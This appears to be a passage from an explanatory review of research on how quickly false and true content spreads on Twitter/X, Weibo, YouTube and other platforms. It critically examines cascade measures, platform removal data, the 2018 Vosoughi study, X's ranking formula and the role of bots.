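A 24-hour window misses later activity. *Whose Advantage?* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2022) followed 1,224 videos about abortion, gun control and Black Lives Matter for 120 days after their upload in 2017. It compared each video's daily YouTube views with the tweets linking to it. For abortion videos, views generally took longer to accumulate than tweets.

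| Content | What the researchers counted | Period | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets, 2023 (Pfeffer and colleagues) | Views | 24 hours | Median 80 minutes |
| YouTube news videos (Sargsyan and colleagues) | Views | 24 hours | Median 6 hours |
| Left-leaning abortion videos, 2017 (Lee and colleagues) | YouTube views | 120 days | 3 days or less for 75% of videos |
| The same left-leaning videos | Tweets | 120 days | 2 days or less for 75% |
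| Right-leaning abortion videos, 2017 (Lee and colleagues) | YouTube views | 120 days | 9 days or less for 75% |
| The same right-leaning videos | Tweets | 120 days | 5 days or less for 75% |

Tweets and views did not always accumulate in the same order. After one day, 57% of the left-leaning abortion videos had half of their views, but only 47% had half of their tweets. Lee and colleagues included only videos with at least 100 tweets and 100 views. Their tweet counts measure when people shared a video, not when others saw those tweets.

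How people find a post explains much of the difference in timing. In a feed of followed accounts, newer posts soon push older ones down, so most views come early. But people search for a video when its subject interests them, which may be months after its upload. Sargsyan and colleagues cite earlier research that linked bursts of YouTube views to outside search traffic and referrals.

Recommendation can be slow at first because the software learns from how early viewers react. For this reason, *Prestige bias drives the viral spread of content reposted by influencers* (2024) limited one analysis of X to the first 30 minutes after posting, although it assumed the delay rather than measuring it. Recommendation can also revive old content. YouTube's *Report September 2025* (2025) explains that the "Up Next" panel suggests videos based on what someone is watching, so an old video can gain views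 whenever people watch something related. A false video on YouTube may therefore keep some potential to spread faster long after a typical tweet would have lost most of its own.

### Differences in shape after five hours

Platform data from the same early hours also show who reposted from whom. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Fake news propagate differently from real news even at early stages*, compared 1,701 false and 492 true items on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform, between 2011 and 2016. All had more than 200 reposts.

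The researchers sorted reposters into layers. People in the first layer reposted directly from the original poster, people in the second reposted from those in the first, and so on. The layer ratio is the size of the second layer divided by the size of the first. In the study's example of a typical false item, about 45% of users were in the first layer, compared with 78% in its example of a typical true one.

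Their other main measure, heterogeneity, shows how far a few users dominate the network. If *k* is the number of repost links that a user has, and angle brackets mean an average over all users, then:

*H* = √⟨*k*²⟩ / ⟨*k*⟩

*H* is highest in a star, a network where everyone reposts directly from the author. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the logarithm of each network's *H* with that of a star of the same size. If 400 people repost an item directly from its author, the network is a star and its layer ratio is zero. If 20 people repost from the author and 19 more repost from each of them, the total is still 400, but the layer ratio is 19 and *H* is less than a quarter of the star's. False items tended to spread more like the second network.

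To measure the separation, the team grouped networks with similar values and calculated how often the more likely label, true or false, would be right in each group. They gave the two classes equal weight, so a score of 50% would mean no separation. Five hours after the first repost, the layer ratio scored 74.4% and heterogeneity 74.1%. With all reposts included, the scores were 75.0% and 78.2%, so most of the separation had appeared by five hours.

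The type of account that posted the true items may explain some of the difference. Official accounts, such as those of government agencies and newspapers, posted 441 of the 492 true items. These accounts often have many followers who repost from them directly, which produces a star-shaped network whether or not the content is true. Zhao and colleagues checked the 51 true items from other accounts and got scores of 74.0% for the layer ratio and 71.3% for heterogeneity. Another 2,000 true items from non-official accounts gave similar results. These checks weaken the case for account type as an explanation, though comparing accounts with similar follower counts would be a better test.

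The Japanese Twitter data add less evidence. They contain only 27 false and 28 true networks, all from the week after the March 2011 earthquake, and most of the true tweets again came from official accounts. The team also had to reconstruct the chains from usernames in the text of tweets.

Like structural virality, these measures describe a cascade's shape, not its pace, so they don't show that false items spread faster. The study also included only items that eventually passed 200 reposts, whereas a moderator watching a new post doesn't know whether it will. Five hours is also well beyond the half-life of a typical tweet, though items with hundreds of reposts probably last longer than most.

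Repeating the analysis on X would be harder because links in the cascades are missing. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) inferred these links from the accounts each person followed and calculated the shape of cascades every 15 minutes. The study generally collected reposts afterwards, so deleted ones were missing.

### What platforms report about views before removal

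Platforms have the full history of views but publish only small parts of it. YouTube counts how many views a video had before removal. In the first half of 2025, it removed 4,060 videos in the European Union under its misinformation policies, and 531 of them had no views. YouTube's quarterly enforcement report gives the same breakdown for all removed videos worldwide.

| Views before removal | Misinformation, EU, January–June 2025 | All policies, worldwide, one quarter |
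|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.1% | 54.9% |
| 1–10 | 35.2% | 25.3% |
| 11–100 | 20.8% | 9.5% |
| 101–1,000 | 16.4% | 6.5% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 10.0% | 2.6% |
| More than 10,000 | 4.6% | 1.3% |

The columns cover different places and periods, but the worldwide figure is clearly a poor guide to misinformation. Misinformation accounted for 62,272 of the 9.5 million videos in that quarter, less than 1%, while child safety accounted for more than half. The worldwide share also changes a lot. For the third quarter of 2025, TBS's *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals* put the share removed before a first view at 38%.

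Even the figures for misinformation can mislead, because they count videos, not views. The 69% of EU removals with 100 views or fewer had at most about 99,000 views in total. The 186 videos with more than 10,000 views each had at least 1.86 million in total, more than 18 times as many.

The figures also don't measure how quickly YouTube caught a video. If a video had no views, YouTube may have caught it within seconds or only after a month. Some posts would have had no audience even if left up. In Pfeffer and colleagues' longer sample, 8.5% of tweets still had no views after 24 hours.

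TikTok publishes data on how quickly it removes content, and IT-Online reports that it removed 94.4% of flagged content within 24 hours of posting. But two-thirds of the tweets in the 2023 study gained no more than 10% in views over the following two days, so removing them at the 24-hour mark would have prevented few views. TikTok also says in its *Report March 2026* (2026) that it "proactively" removed more than 98% of the videos that broke its integrity and authenticity policies in the second half of 2025. This means it removed them before anyone reported them, but many people could have watched them by then.

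All these percentages describe content that the platforms found and removed. YouTube's Violative View Rate covers some of the rule-breaking content that YouTube missed. YouTube reviews a sample of viewed videos and estimates what share of all views went to videos that broke its rules. The rate leaves out spam and live broadcasts, and it doesn't show how old a video was when people watched it.

### What outsiders cannot see

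Pfeffer and colleagues used a free research service that let them read view counts as often as they needed. X withdrew free academic access later in 2023, which made the study much harder to repeat. Researchers who have only a record of posts and reposts must estimate views. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) assumes that everyone sees a fixed number of tweets, plus a further number for each retweet they made in the previous period. Two people who never retweet therefore get the same estimate, even if one reads X all day and the other hardly opens it.

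View counts alone do not explain why an audience grows. *Friends as Sensors* (2026) found that right-leaning posts on X gained impressions relative to other posts during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Without X's internal data, the study could not separate the effects of X's ranking system from those of user enthusiasm or paid promotion.

Other platforms have different gaps:

- **TikTok:** *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) analysed the totals that TikTok gives researchers for each video's views, likes, shares and comments. To turn totals into a curve, a researcher has to request them repeatedly from the moment of posting.
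- **Telegram:** The view count includes views of forwarded copies, and a repeat view by the same person counts again after four days, according to the *Brazilian Social Media Anti-vaccine Information Disorder Dataset* (2026). It is neither reach nor a full count of impressions. *TeleScope* (2025) adds that Telegram's research interface provides no platform-wide totals for views, forwards or reactions.
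- **Bluesky:** A public stream carries every post, which allowed DeVerna and colleagues to sample 4,710 repost cascades from March 2024. It is good for timing reposts but doesn't show when people merely read something.

Posts that disappear before researchers can collect them are a problem for all platform research, especially research on false content, which platforms and users often remove. For *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025), researchers tried to collect every post from a single hour in April 2024. Users had created about 12 million, but only 5 million were still available. Earlier research cited in Yang and Xu's *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) found that Weibo censors had in some cases deleted 3% of sensitive posts within 30 minutes and 90% within 24 hours.

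Yang and Xu reduced this problem by checking 165 government and media accounts about every five minutes and saving most new posts and comments before anyone could delete them. But they had to choose the accounts in advance, and a false claim can start with an account they didn't choose.

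## Does false content spread faster than true content?

Among fact-checked claims on Twitter, false ones reached large numbers of sharers sooner than true ones. Individual reshares came no faster for false claims, so the most likely reason is that more people reshared them. Much of the evidence comes from a single dataset that ends in 2016, and some studies of other posts suggest the opposite.

### The largest comparison

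Twitter gave Vosoughi, Roy and Aral access to its full archive for *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), so deleted posts were less of a problem for them than for most researchers. They looked for claims that any of six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, had rated. They started with about 500,000 tweets that linked to these organisations' websites and kept those that replied directly to another tweet. If the linked fact-check matched the tweet being replied to, they labelled that tweet with the fact-check's verdict. They then searched for other original tweets with the same image, link or text, and collected all the retweets.

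This produced about 126,000 cascades involving about 3 million people. The cascades carried 2,448 rumours, the paper's word for any claim that spreads on Twitter, whether true or false. Of these, 1,699 were false, 490 were true and 259 were mixed. Although the search covered 2006 to 2017, the earliest cascade dates from October 2008 and the latest from December 2016.

True rumours took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and about 20 times as long to reach a depth of 10. The top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. These figures count people who tweeted or retweeted the claim, not everyone who saw it, because the study had no data on views.

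Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false rumours were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, after adjusting for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status. The 70% is an increase in the odds, which would raise a 1% chance of being retweeted to about 1.7%, but a 50% chance to only 63%. The model had 3.72 million observations, almost exactly the number of participants in the true and false cascades, so it seems to cover people who posted or retweeted a rumour, not everyone who saw one.

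Neither the accounts nor the topics seem to explain the gap. People who spread false rumours had fewer followers on average, were less active and were less often verified. False political rumours spread faster than other false rumours, but politics made up a larger share of the true cascades (39%) than of the false ones (33%).

To look for an explanation, the team tested whether false rumours were more novel than true ones. It sampled 4,769 people who had retweeted a rumour, along with 24,577 tweets posted in the previous 60 days by accounts they followed. It used a topic model, software that sorts text into themes, to measure how much each rumour differed from the earlier tweets in that person's feed. False rumours differed more on all three measures. The team also counted emotional words in replies. Replies to false rumours contained more words linked to surprise and disgust, while replies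 to true ones contained more words linked to sadness, anticipation, joy and trust.

Vosoughi and colleagues do not claim that novelty causes retweets. The evidence from replies is even harder to interpret. Some people may have been disgusted that anyone was spreading a falsehood, rather than by the rumour itself, and the team had found its rumours through replies that linked to fact-checks.

The paper's best-known conclusion is that people, not bots, are responsible for the gap. The main analysis excluded the 13.2% of accounts that software flagged as probable bots. Including them made true and false cascades larger by about the same proportion. However, the gap narrowed when the team set the software to flag more accounts. With the usual setting, 39% of false cascades and 25% of true ones had at least one retweet. With a setting that flagged 27% of accounts, the figures were 26% and 21%.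 That setting probably also removed many real people, so the change doesn't prove that bots caused part of the gap, but it makes the conclusion less secure.

The cascades are also not all independent evidence, since many carry the same rumour and only 490 rumours were true. The supplement gives standard errors that allow for this. The difference in average cascade size, on a logarithmic scale, is about 2.4 of these standard errors, which is reasonable evidence of a difference but much weaker than a sample of 126,000 might suggest.

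### What "six times as long" measures

The six-fold figure is an average over cascades that reached 1,500 people, and very few true ones did. The largest true cascade reached 1,649 people, so every true cascade in the average was close to its final size when it reached 1,500. The largest false cascade reached 46,895, so a false one could pass 1,500 early in its growth.

This can produce a large ratio even when true and false claims spread on the same schedule. Suppose every cascade approaches its final size *F* according to the same curve, with *t* in hours:

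*N*(*t*) = *F* × (1 − e^(−*t*/10))

A false cascade that ends at 4,500 people passes 1,500 after about four hours, while a true one that ends at 1,649 takes about 24 hours to pass 1,500. Yet both have a half-life of 6.9 hours, and at any given age they have completed the same fraction of their growth.

The published figures don't show how much of the real ratio arises in this way, so a ratio of six is not evidence that people pass on falsehoods more quickly. The difference would still matter to a moderator, because the false cascade in the example has more sharers at every hour.

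The comparison at depth 10 has the same weakness. The greatest depth of any true cascade is 10 in the main paper and 12 in the supplement. Either way, the true cascades in that average had almost stopped getting deeper.

### More sharing without quicker sharing

Juul and Ugander (2021) used the same Twitter data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, but compared true cascades only with false cascades of the same size. Most of the differences in shape then disappeared. Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) explains that if a true story and a false story had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart from the pattern of their spread. False cascades had looked deeper and broader because more of them were large. The method can detect real differences in shape, since cascades of videos, images,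 news and petitions still differed after matching.

Juul and Ugander conclude that true and false news spread by similar mechanisms, but that false news is more infectious: people are more likely to pass it on. Juul told Stanford News that false news spreads "person to person at a higher rate". "Rate" here refers to the chance that someone shares a claim, not how soon they share it.

A small difference in infectiousness can produce a large difference in cascade size. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media*, calculated from the same data that each participant in a false cascade received 0.977 retweets on average, compared with 0.879 in a true one. With these averages as branching numbers, the Hawkes model described earlier gives an expected size of about 43 people for a false cascade and 8 for a true one, so an 11% difference in retweets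 per person leads to a five-fold difference in size.

The table uses the same model to show how this would affect speed if false and true claims had identical delays, averaging ten minutes between a share and the reshares it causes.

| | False | True |
|---|---|---|
| Branching number | 0.977 | 0.879 |
| Expected total, with the original | 43 | 8 |
| Expected reshares in the first hour | 5.5 | 3.7 |
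| Time to half the expected reshares | 5 hours | 57 minutes |

The false claim gains more reshares in the first hour but has a much longer half-life, because people keep resharing it after they have nearly stopped resharing the true one. An analyst would therefore call the false claim faster if measuring reshares per hour, but slower if measuring half-life.

The real data show a similar pattern, with the median retweet coming 12.1 hours after the original tweet for false rumours and 1.5 hours after it for true ones. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media* (Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel, 2021) found that false cascades also lasted longer, with an average of 150 hours between the original tweet and the last retweet, compared with 72 hours for true ones. A cascade that lasts a long time can still spread quickly at first. Larger cascades also tend to last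 longer because they contain more retweets, any of which might come late.

Pröllochs and Feuerriegel found that people passed on false rumours more slowly than true ones. The median delay between one share and the next was 4.5 hours in false cascades and 46 minutes in true ones. Most of that gap disappeared once they adjusted for the age of the cascade, its depth and the characteristics of the users, but delays for false rumours remained about 12% longer.

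The adjusted difference also varied within cascades. Retweets of false rumours slowed down more than retweets of true ones as a cascade aged, but sped up more at greater depths. Pröllochs and Feuerriegel interpret the greater speed-up as herd behaviour, in which people copy those who shared the claim before them. But people many steps from the original poster may also be more sympathetic to the claim.

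### Findings that depend on reconstructed cascades

Twitter's data doesn't show whose retweet a person reshared, so Vosoughi and colleagues inferred these links from timing and from who followed whom. If someone didn't follow the original poster but did follow an earlier retweeter, the researchers assumed that the person had retweeted from that retweeter. A retweet's depth and delay both depend on these inferred links.

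DeVerna and colleagues rebuilt cascades from this dataset and give the details in a version of their study titled *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024). They filled in the missing links in 28,062 cascades of at least three people by choosing the source of each retweet at random, with more weight on accounts that had many followers or had shared the claim recently. They tried nine weightings of these two factors and rebuilt every cascade 100 times under each.

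For cascades of more than about 100 people, the rebuilt versions had very few links in common with the originals. Their average similarity was below 0.2, on a scale from 0 (no links in common) to 1 (identical links). The random versions of a single cascade also differed widely from one another. The team compared the overall distributions of depth, breadth and structural virality between every pair of methods, and 122 of the 135 comparisons showed a significant difference.

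These tests show that a figure such as "depth 10" depends heavily on the method. They can't show which version is right, because no record of the true links exists. The comparison between true and false rumours could still hold, because the same method produced both sets of cascades. But larger cascades leave more room for error, and the false cascades were larger, so the errors may not cancel out.

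Results that use only the time and number of retweets avoid this problem.

| Measure | False | True | Which is faster? | Depends on inferred links? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to 1,500 sharers | 1 (baseline) | About 6 times as long | False | No |
| Time to depth 10 | 1 (baseline) | About 20 times as long | False | Yes |
| Cascades with at least one retweet | 39% | 25% | Not a measure of speed | No |
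| Median age of the cascade at a retweet | 12.1 hours | 1.5 hours | True | No |
| Mean time from first tweet to last retweet | 150 hours | 72 hours | Not a measure of speed | No |
| Median delay between one share and the next | 4.5 hours | 46 minutes | True | Yes |

Cascade depth, structural virality and maximum breadth all depend on inferred links. The widely quoted 20-fold figure compares how quickly cascades reached a given depth, so it is less reliable than the six-fold one. It is also less reliable because few true cascades got that deep.

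### Results from other data

*A Study on Information Disorders on Social Networks*, a Chilean study by Mendoza, Valenzuela and colleagues (2023), supports the idea that false content spreads faster than true content. Three Chilean fact-checking teams had rated claims between October 2019 and October 2021, a period of mass protests, the pandemic and a presidential election. The researchers traced 307 of these claims to Twitter, of which 129 were true, 113 false and 65 imprecise (half-truths and outdated claims). False content took about two hours to involve 3,000 users, compared with about six hours for true content.

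The researchers built these cascades from replies, not retweets. Twitter records which tweet a reply answers, so they didn't have to infer the links. But people also reply to object, so if a false claim draws 3,000 replies in two hours, many of them may be objections.

The result also doesn't apply to a typical claim, since the average final size was 457 for false threads and 485 for true ones, both far below 3,000 users. The largest false thread reached only 3,570, compared with 14,237 for the largest true one. A larger final size therefore doesn't explain why false content reached 3,000 first, though it might in the 2018 study. However, the comparison may involve only a few threads, and some of the largest true ones were long discussions of the first COVID-19 alert in Chile.

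Mendoza and colleagues also say that false information spread faster on Facebook, but their Facebook data contain no times and measure only the volume of reactions. On average, 20 false items drew about 19,300 reactions each, and 12 true items drew about 5,400.

In *Network Inference from a Mixture of Diffusion Models for Fake News Mitigation*, Sharma, He and colleagues (2020) found longer gaps between posts for false content than for true content in two older Twitter datasets. One had 60 false and 51 true stories from 2006 to 2009, and the other had 498 false and 494 true stories from 2015. In both, the difference was too large to plausibly be due to chance.

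The stories in these datasets were narratives, in the sense used earlier, because the original researchers had searched for keywords and gathered every matching post. The average story lasted 340 days in the first dataset and 83 days in the second. Over such long periods, the average gap between posts is a poor measure of speed. If a claim gets 1,000 posts in a day and then disappears, the average gap is about a minute and a half. One more post 300 days later raises it to more than seven hours, even though the claim spread just as fast on the first day. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier research in which false stories typically spiked repeatedly, so revivals could account for much of their result.

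Vosoughi and colleagues discuss two further studies that make the answer less clear. Friggeri and colleagues analysed about 4,000 rumours on Facebook and found that true ones got more shares per rumour, with little difference in depth. Vosoughi and colleagues reply that this sample was smaller and earlier than theirs, and that more shares need not mean faster spread. The point about shares is fair, and it applies equally to studies in which false posts get more shares. The other study looked at posts about a hostage crisis and found that those denying a rumour spread faster than those affirming it. It compared two responses to the same rumour, whereas most of the research compares different claims, which may differ in many ways besides their truth.

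### How the choice of posts can create or reverse a gap

All these studies need somebody to decide whether posts are true or false, and people don't choose which posts to check at random. Fact-checkers have little reason to examine an accurate report that nobody doubts. The true rumours in the 2018 study were therefore claims that had seemed questionable enough to check, and they may have little in common with ordinary news. Fact-checkers may also be more likely to check false claims that have already spread widely.

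Suppose there are 1,000 false and 1,000 true posts, and that truth makes no difference to their spread. In each group, 900 posts get 10 shares each and 100 get 1,000 each. Fact-checkers examine half of the widely shared false posts but only 1% of the rest, because they rarely notice falsehoods with few shares. They examine 5% of the true posts, regardless of how often they were shared.

| | False posts checked | True posts checked |
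|---|---|---|
| Large (1,000 shares) | 50 | 5 |
| Small (10 shares) | 9 | 45 |
| Average shares among checked posts | 849 | 109 |

The checked false posts have nearly eight times as many shares as the checked true ones, although the full groups of true and false posts are identical. If the checkers had examined mostly prominent true posts and a cross-section of false ones, true posts would appear to spread more widely. The same bias can affect measures of speed, because larger cascades pass any fixed number of shares sooner.

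In *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) found a similar reversal on Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes, in which Twitter users wrote and rated corrections to one another's posts. They estimated that posts judged misleading got over a third fewer retweets than posts judged not misleading. They suggest this is partly because users tended to check posts by influential accounts, whereas professional fact-checks covered claims from smaller ones. Their result concerns the number of retweets, so it doesn't show which kind of post spread faster.

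To address the problem of selection, Vosoughi and colleagues built a second sample from claims that none of the six organisations had checked. An algorithm searched about 3 million English-language tweets from June to December 2016 until it had found 300 possible rumours. Three students, who did not know about one another, each investigated them. After the team removed false alarms and claims that fact-checkers had already covered, 169 rumours with 13,240 cascades remained. All three students agreed on the verdict for 90% of them. False rumours again spread faster and more widely than true ones.

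This is good evidence that the choices of professional fact-checkers did not create the whole gap. But it can't confirm the six-fold figure, because the largest true cascade in the second sample reached only 128 people, far short of 1,500. The algorithm also had to detect a rumour before the students could check it, so claims that hardly spread were probably still missing, as Vosoughi and colleagues acknowledge.

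The evidence therefore shows only that, among claims that fact-checkers examined on Twitter between 2008 and 2016, false ones got more retweets on average, and the false ones that reached 1,500 sharers did so sooner than the few true ones that got that far. It is much less clear that false content in general spreads faster, and the evidence doesn't give assessors a fixed multiplier to apply to a false post today. Twitter made its ranked feed the default only in 2016, according to DeVerna and colleagues, so most of these cascades spread through a different system from the one X uses now.

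## What makes a false post or claim pick up speed?

A post gains speed if more of its viewers share it, if they share it sooner, or if a platform or a large account suddenly shows it to many new people. Researchers have looked for causes in the post itself, the people who share it and the software that ranks it, but few have run experiments. Most compare posts that differ in many ways at once, and most count total reposts without timing them. A higher total usually means more reposts per hour, but the Twitter rumour data showed that a claim can collect more shares while each share takes longer to arrive.

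### Anger, images and other features of the content

Vosoughi and colleagues found that false rumours were more novel than true ones, but they did not show that novelty caused the retweets. Chuai and Zhao (2020), in *Anger makes fake news viral online*, looked at the emotions in the posts themselves. They collected 22,479 false and 10,000 true items from Weibo, dated between 2011 and 2016, and used a list of emotional words to estimate how much of each item's emotional content was anger, disgust, joy, sadness or fear.

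False items contained more anger and less joy than true ones. The difference was largest for widely shared false items from accounts with few followers. Chuai and Zhao then used regression to predict the number of reposts, adjusting for length, topic, links, the author's followers, and whether the item concerned an emergency. Among false items, raising the share of anger by 0.1 and lowering the share of joy by 0.1 was associated with 5.8 more reposts. If anger replaced another negative emotion and joy stayed the same, the increase was only 2.2. The model is linear, so the other 3.6 must come from the loss of joy, which therefore accounts for more of the estimate than anger does, although the paper's title mentions only anger.

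Chuai and Zhao call this effect causal, but they didn't assign anger to posts at random. A rumour that a hospital turned away a dying child will contain angry words, and people might share it just as readily if it were calmly written. Regression can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the alleged event unless it includes a measure of how shocking that event is. The sample is also uneven, because the true items came from verified accounts, while the false ones had spread widely before an official Weibo committee ruled on them.

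The researchers also surveyed Weibo users about 15 news items and received 1,291 valid responses. Angry items gave people stronger motives to share information and to relieve their own anxiety than joyful items did. This makes the explanation more plausible, but the items differed in more than emotion, and people's stated motives may not match what they do online. A better test would be to show people the same claim in angrier and calmer wordings.

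New reposts of the false Weibo items peaked less than an hour after posting. But the emotion models predict how many reposts an item gets, not when it gets them, so they don't show that angrier items peak sooner.

Format seems to matter too. Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, studied 82,076 misleading posts on X, all with a Community Note that raters had found helpful. After adjusting for the topic and the author's account, they found that posts with videos got 46% more reposts than posts without media, and posts with images got 30% more. Posts with a negative tone got 26% more reposts than neutral ones, even though they got about 10% fewer impressions. These are also associations, so they don't show that format or tone caused the extra reposts.

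Counts of emotional appeals in false claims are even weaker evidence. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, classified the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims. About 65% appealed to emotion and 30% to fear, but appeals to authority were as common as appeals to emotion. The counts reflect what fact-checkers come across, and a strategy can be common in claims that don't spread.

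### Heavy sharers

A small number of people do much of the sharing of misinformation. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched Twitter accounts to US voter records and found that 0.1% of the matched users accounted for nearly 80% of shares from fake news sources. Such heavy sharers could give a false post a quick start because they use the platform constantly and have accepted similar claims before. Tschofenig and colleagues found that people who have just endorsed one conspiracy narrative are much more likely to endorse another.

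A false post that starts fast among heavy sharers may slow down, because many of them probably follow one another and the post can run out of new people to reach. The figures also don't show how much more slowly false posts would spread without heavy sharers. A platform could find out only by limiting resharing for a random selection of them and comparing what happened to the posts they normally pass on.

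The effect of a large account is easier to establish, because its repost puts a claim directly in front of its followers. It is harder to say how much of the later growth the account caused, because popular accounts often share posts that are already doing well, and some of those would have kept growing anyway.

### How X's scoring formula treats likes and replies

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, argue that part of the explanation lies in one step of X's ranking system. For each post that might appear in a user's feed, the system predicts the probability *p* of various actions, such as a like or a reply. It multiplies each probability by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

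*S* = Σ *w*ₖ*p*ₖ

In the code that X published in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Because the formula adds everything together, enough predicted likes can make up for a missing reply, at a rate of 27 to 1. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility". They regard likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quote posts as more thoughtful responses, though this division is rough because some replies are just one-word insults.

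In one comparison of posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of all responses (replies, reposts and quotes) to posts linking to low-credibility sources, compared with 46% for high-credibility sources. This fits the idea that less reliable sources depend more on quick reactions.

They propose a threshold rule that reduces a post's score if the system expects few thoughtful responses. If *S*ₛ is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, the new score is:

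*S* × 1/(1 + e^(−(*S*ₛ − *θ*)/*c*))

Here *θ* is the threshold, and *c* sets how sharply the penalty takes effect. The table applies the rule to two invented posts, with *θ* = 1, *c* = 0.25 and no predicted quotes.

| | Post C | Post D |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a reply | 2% | 8% |
| Predicted chance of a repost | 60% | 9% |
| Predicted chance of a like | 80% | 20% |
| Points from replies | 0.27 | 1.08 |
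| Points from reposts and likes | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Score under X's 2023 formula | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| Multiplier under the threshold rule | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Score under the threshold rule | 0.065 | 0.74 |

X's formula ranks posts C and D equally, even though D is four times as likely to get a reply. Under the threshold rule, D scores about 11 times as high as C.

### What the simulation found

Li and Gao could not change X's feed, so they simulated it. From 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election, they labelled the 2.2% that linked to news sites on their lists of low- and high-credibility sources. They trained a ranking model with the same general design as X's on the posts, and each post's score determined how many times the simulated platform showed it. They then ran 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 high-credibility posts through the simulation 100 times under each scoring rule.

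The results below show how each rule changed the gap between the two groups, defined as the low-credibility average minus the high-credibility average.

| Scoring rule | Change in exposure gap | Change in gap in cascade size |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | −37.8 | −8.6 |
| Quick reactions count only in proportion to predicted replies and quotes | −16.1 | −3.8 |
| Penalty for a high ratio of quick reactions to replies and quotes | −2.6 | −0.8 |
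| X's formula with the reply weight halved | +1.5 | +0.5 |

A change of 37.8 is large, because the simulation shows a post with a median score about 101 times on average. Changing the weights had much less effect. Li and Gao tried 2,083 sets of weights, and 74% moved the gap in favour of low-credibility posts, but only 1% had even half the effect of the threshold rule.

Li and Gao describe the negative numbers as narrowing the gap, which is confusing because low-credibility posts were already behind. On the real platform, these posts averaged about a third as many impressions as high-credibility posts, and the threshold rule pushes them further behind. Li and Gao acknowledge that low-credibility posts do not necessarily get more engagement. They argue that these posts get more exposure than they would if the formula required thoughtful responses, a much narrower claim than the paper's title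 suggests.

Even that advantage looks small under the 2023 weights. In Li and Gao's average predictions, low-credibility posts got about 0.03 points more than high-credibility ones from reposts and likes, but about 0.6 points less from replies because they drew fewer of them.

The threshold rule's practical benefit is also modest. With *θ* set at 2, low-credibility posts' share of all exposure fell by 8%, so a share of 20% would become about 18.4%. The rule mostly reorders posts in the middle of the ranking, and the top 10% of posts were the same with or without it. That is good for a platform worried about losing engagement, but the rule would do little about the posts the system promotes most, which are the most likely to spread fast.

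A further limitation is that the study measures how much exposure a post gets but assumes the timing. The simulation fixes each post's total exposure at the start and spreads it over 24 hours on a preset schedule. A burst of early likes therefore never brings a post more viewers, although this feedback is the most obvious way for a ranking system to make a post accelerate.

The other problem is that the labels rate sources rather than claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts, and the threshold rule lowered those rated misleading slightly less than the others. The result was similar for posts with Community Notes. The rule might reduce the reach of unreliable websites, but there is no sign that it would slow false claims in particular.

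### Later changes to X, and an experiment on Facebook

X has since changed its system, releasing new code in January 2026 and adding the ranking weights on August 13. According to Li and Gao, the new formula still adds up predictions, but replies and quotes now each have a weight of 5.0. If nothing else had changed, post C in the example would now score 1.10 and post D 0.59. Real posts are seldom so lopsided, and when Li and Gao put the new weights into their simulation, the credibility gap did not change by a statistically significant amount.

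However, their simulation leaves out much of the new system. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports that X values copying a post's link as much as 40 likes, gives new authors a bonus and penalises negative reactions. Someone may copy a link to share it in a private chat, where public counts would not include the share.

Published weights also go out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that platforms often adjust them, and that Twitter had updated its file once soon after the original release. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, writes that X's earlier promises of transparency fell short.

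Experiments on real users give better causal evidence about ranking. In the best-known one, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed around the 2020 US election. These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than those who kept the ranked feed, so ranking was reducing exposure to such sources at that time. The experiment did not measure how quickly individual posts spread and provides little evidence about X, but it is a good reason not to assume that every ranking system favours falsehood.

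### Bots and coordinated accounts

Automated accounts can repost within seconds, so they could have the most influence when a post has hardly any audience. Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, examined 14 million tweets that shared 400,000 articles in 2016 and 2017. Accounts that were likely bots were especially active just after an article from a low-credibility source appeared, before it went viral. They also mentioned and replied to accounts with many followers, presumably to get them to repost it.

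In the Hawkes model from earlier, with a branching number of 0.9 and an average delay of ten minutes, one post leads to about four reshares in its first hour. If 20 bots reposted it at once and each repost prompted as many reshares as an ordinary one, they would add about 82 more in that hour. The post would spread much faster without being more appealing, because each sharer would still produce only 0.9 further sharers on average.

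That is close to the best case for the operator. Bots tend to have few real followers, and if the bots all reach the same people, later reposts add little, as *Attentional DoS* found for repeated content on X.

The evidence on bots is observational too. Many bots share everything from certain websites, so they would be among the first to share an article even if they had no effect on how far it spread. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false rumours still spread more widely than true ones after they removed likely bots from the data, which suggests that bots are not the main reason for the difference. Bots may still determine which false posts get early shares.

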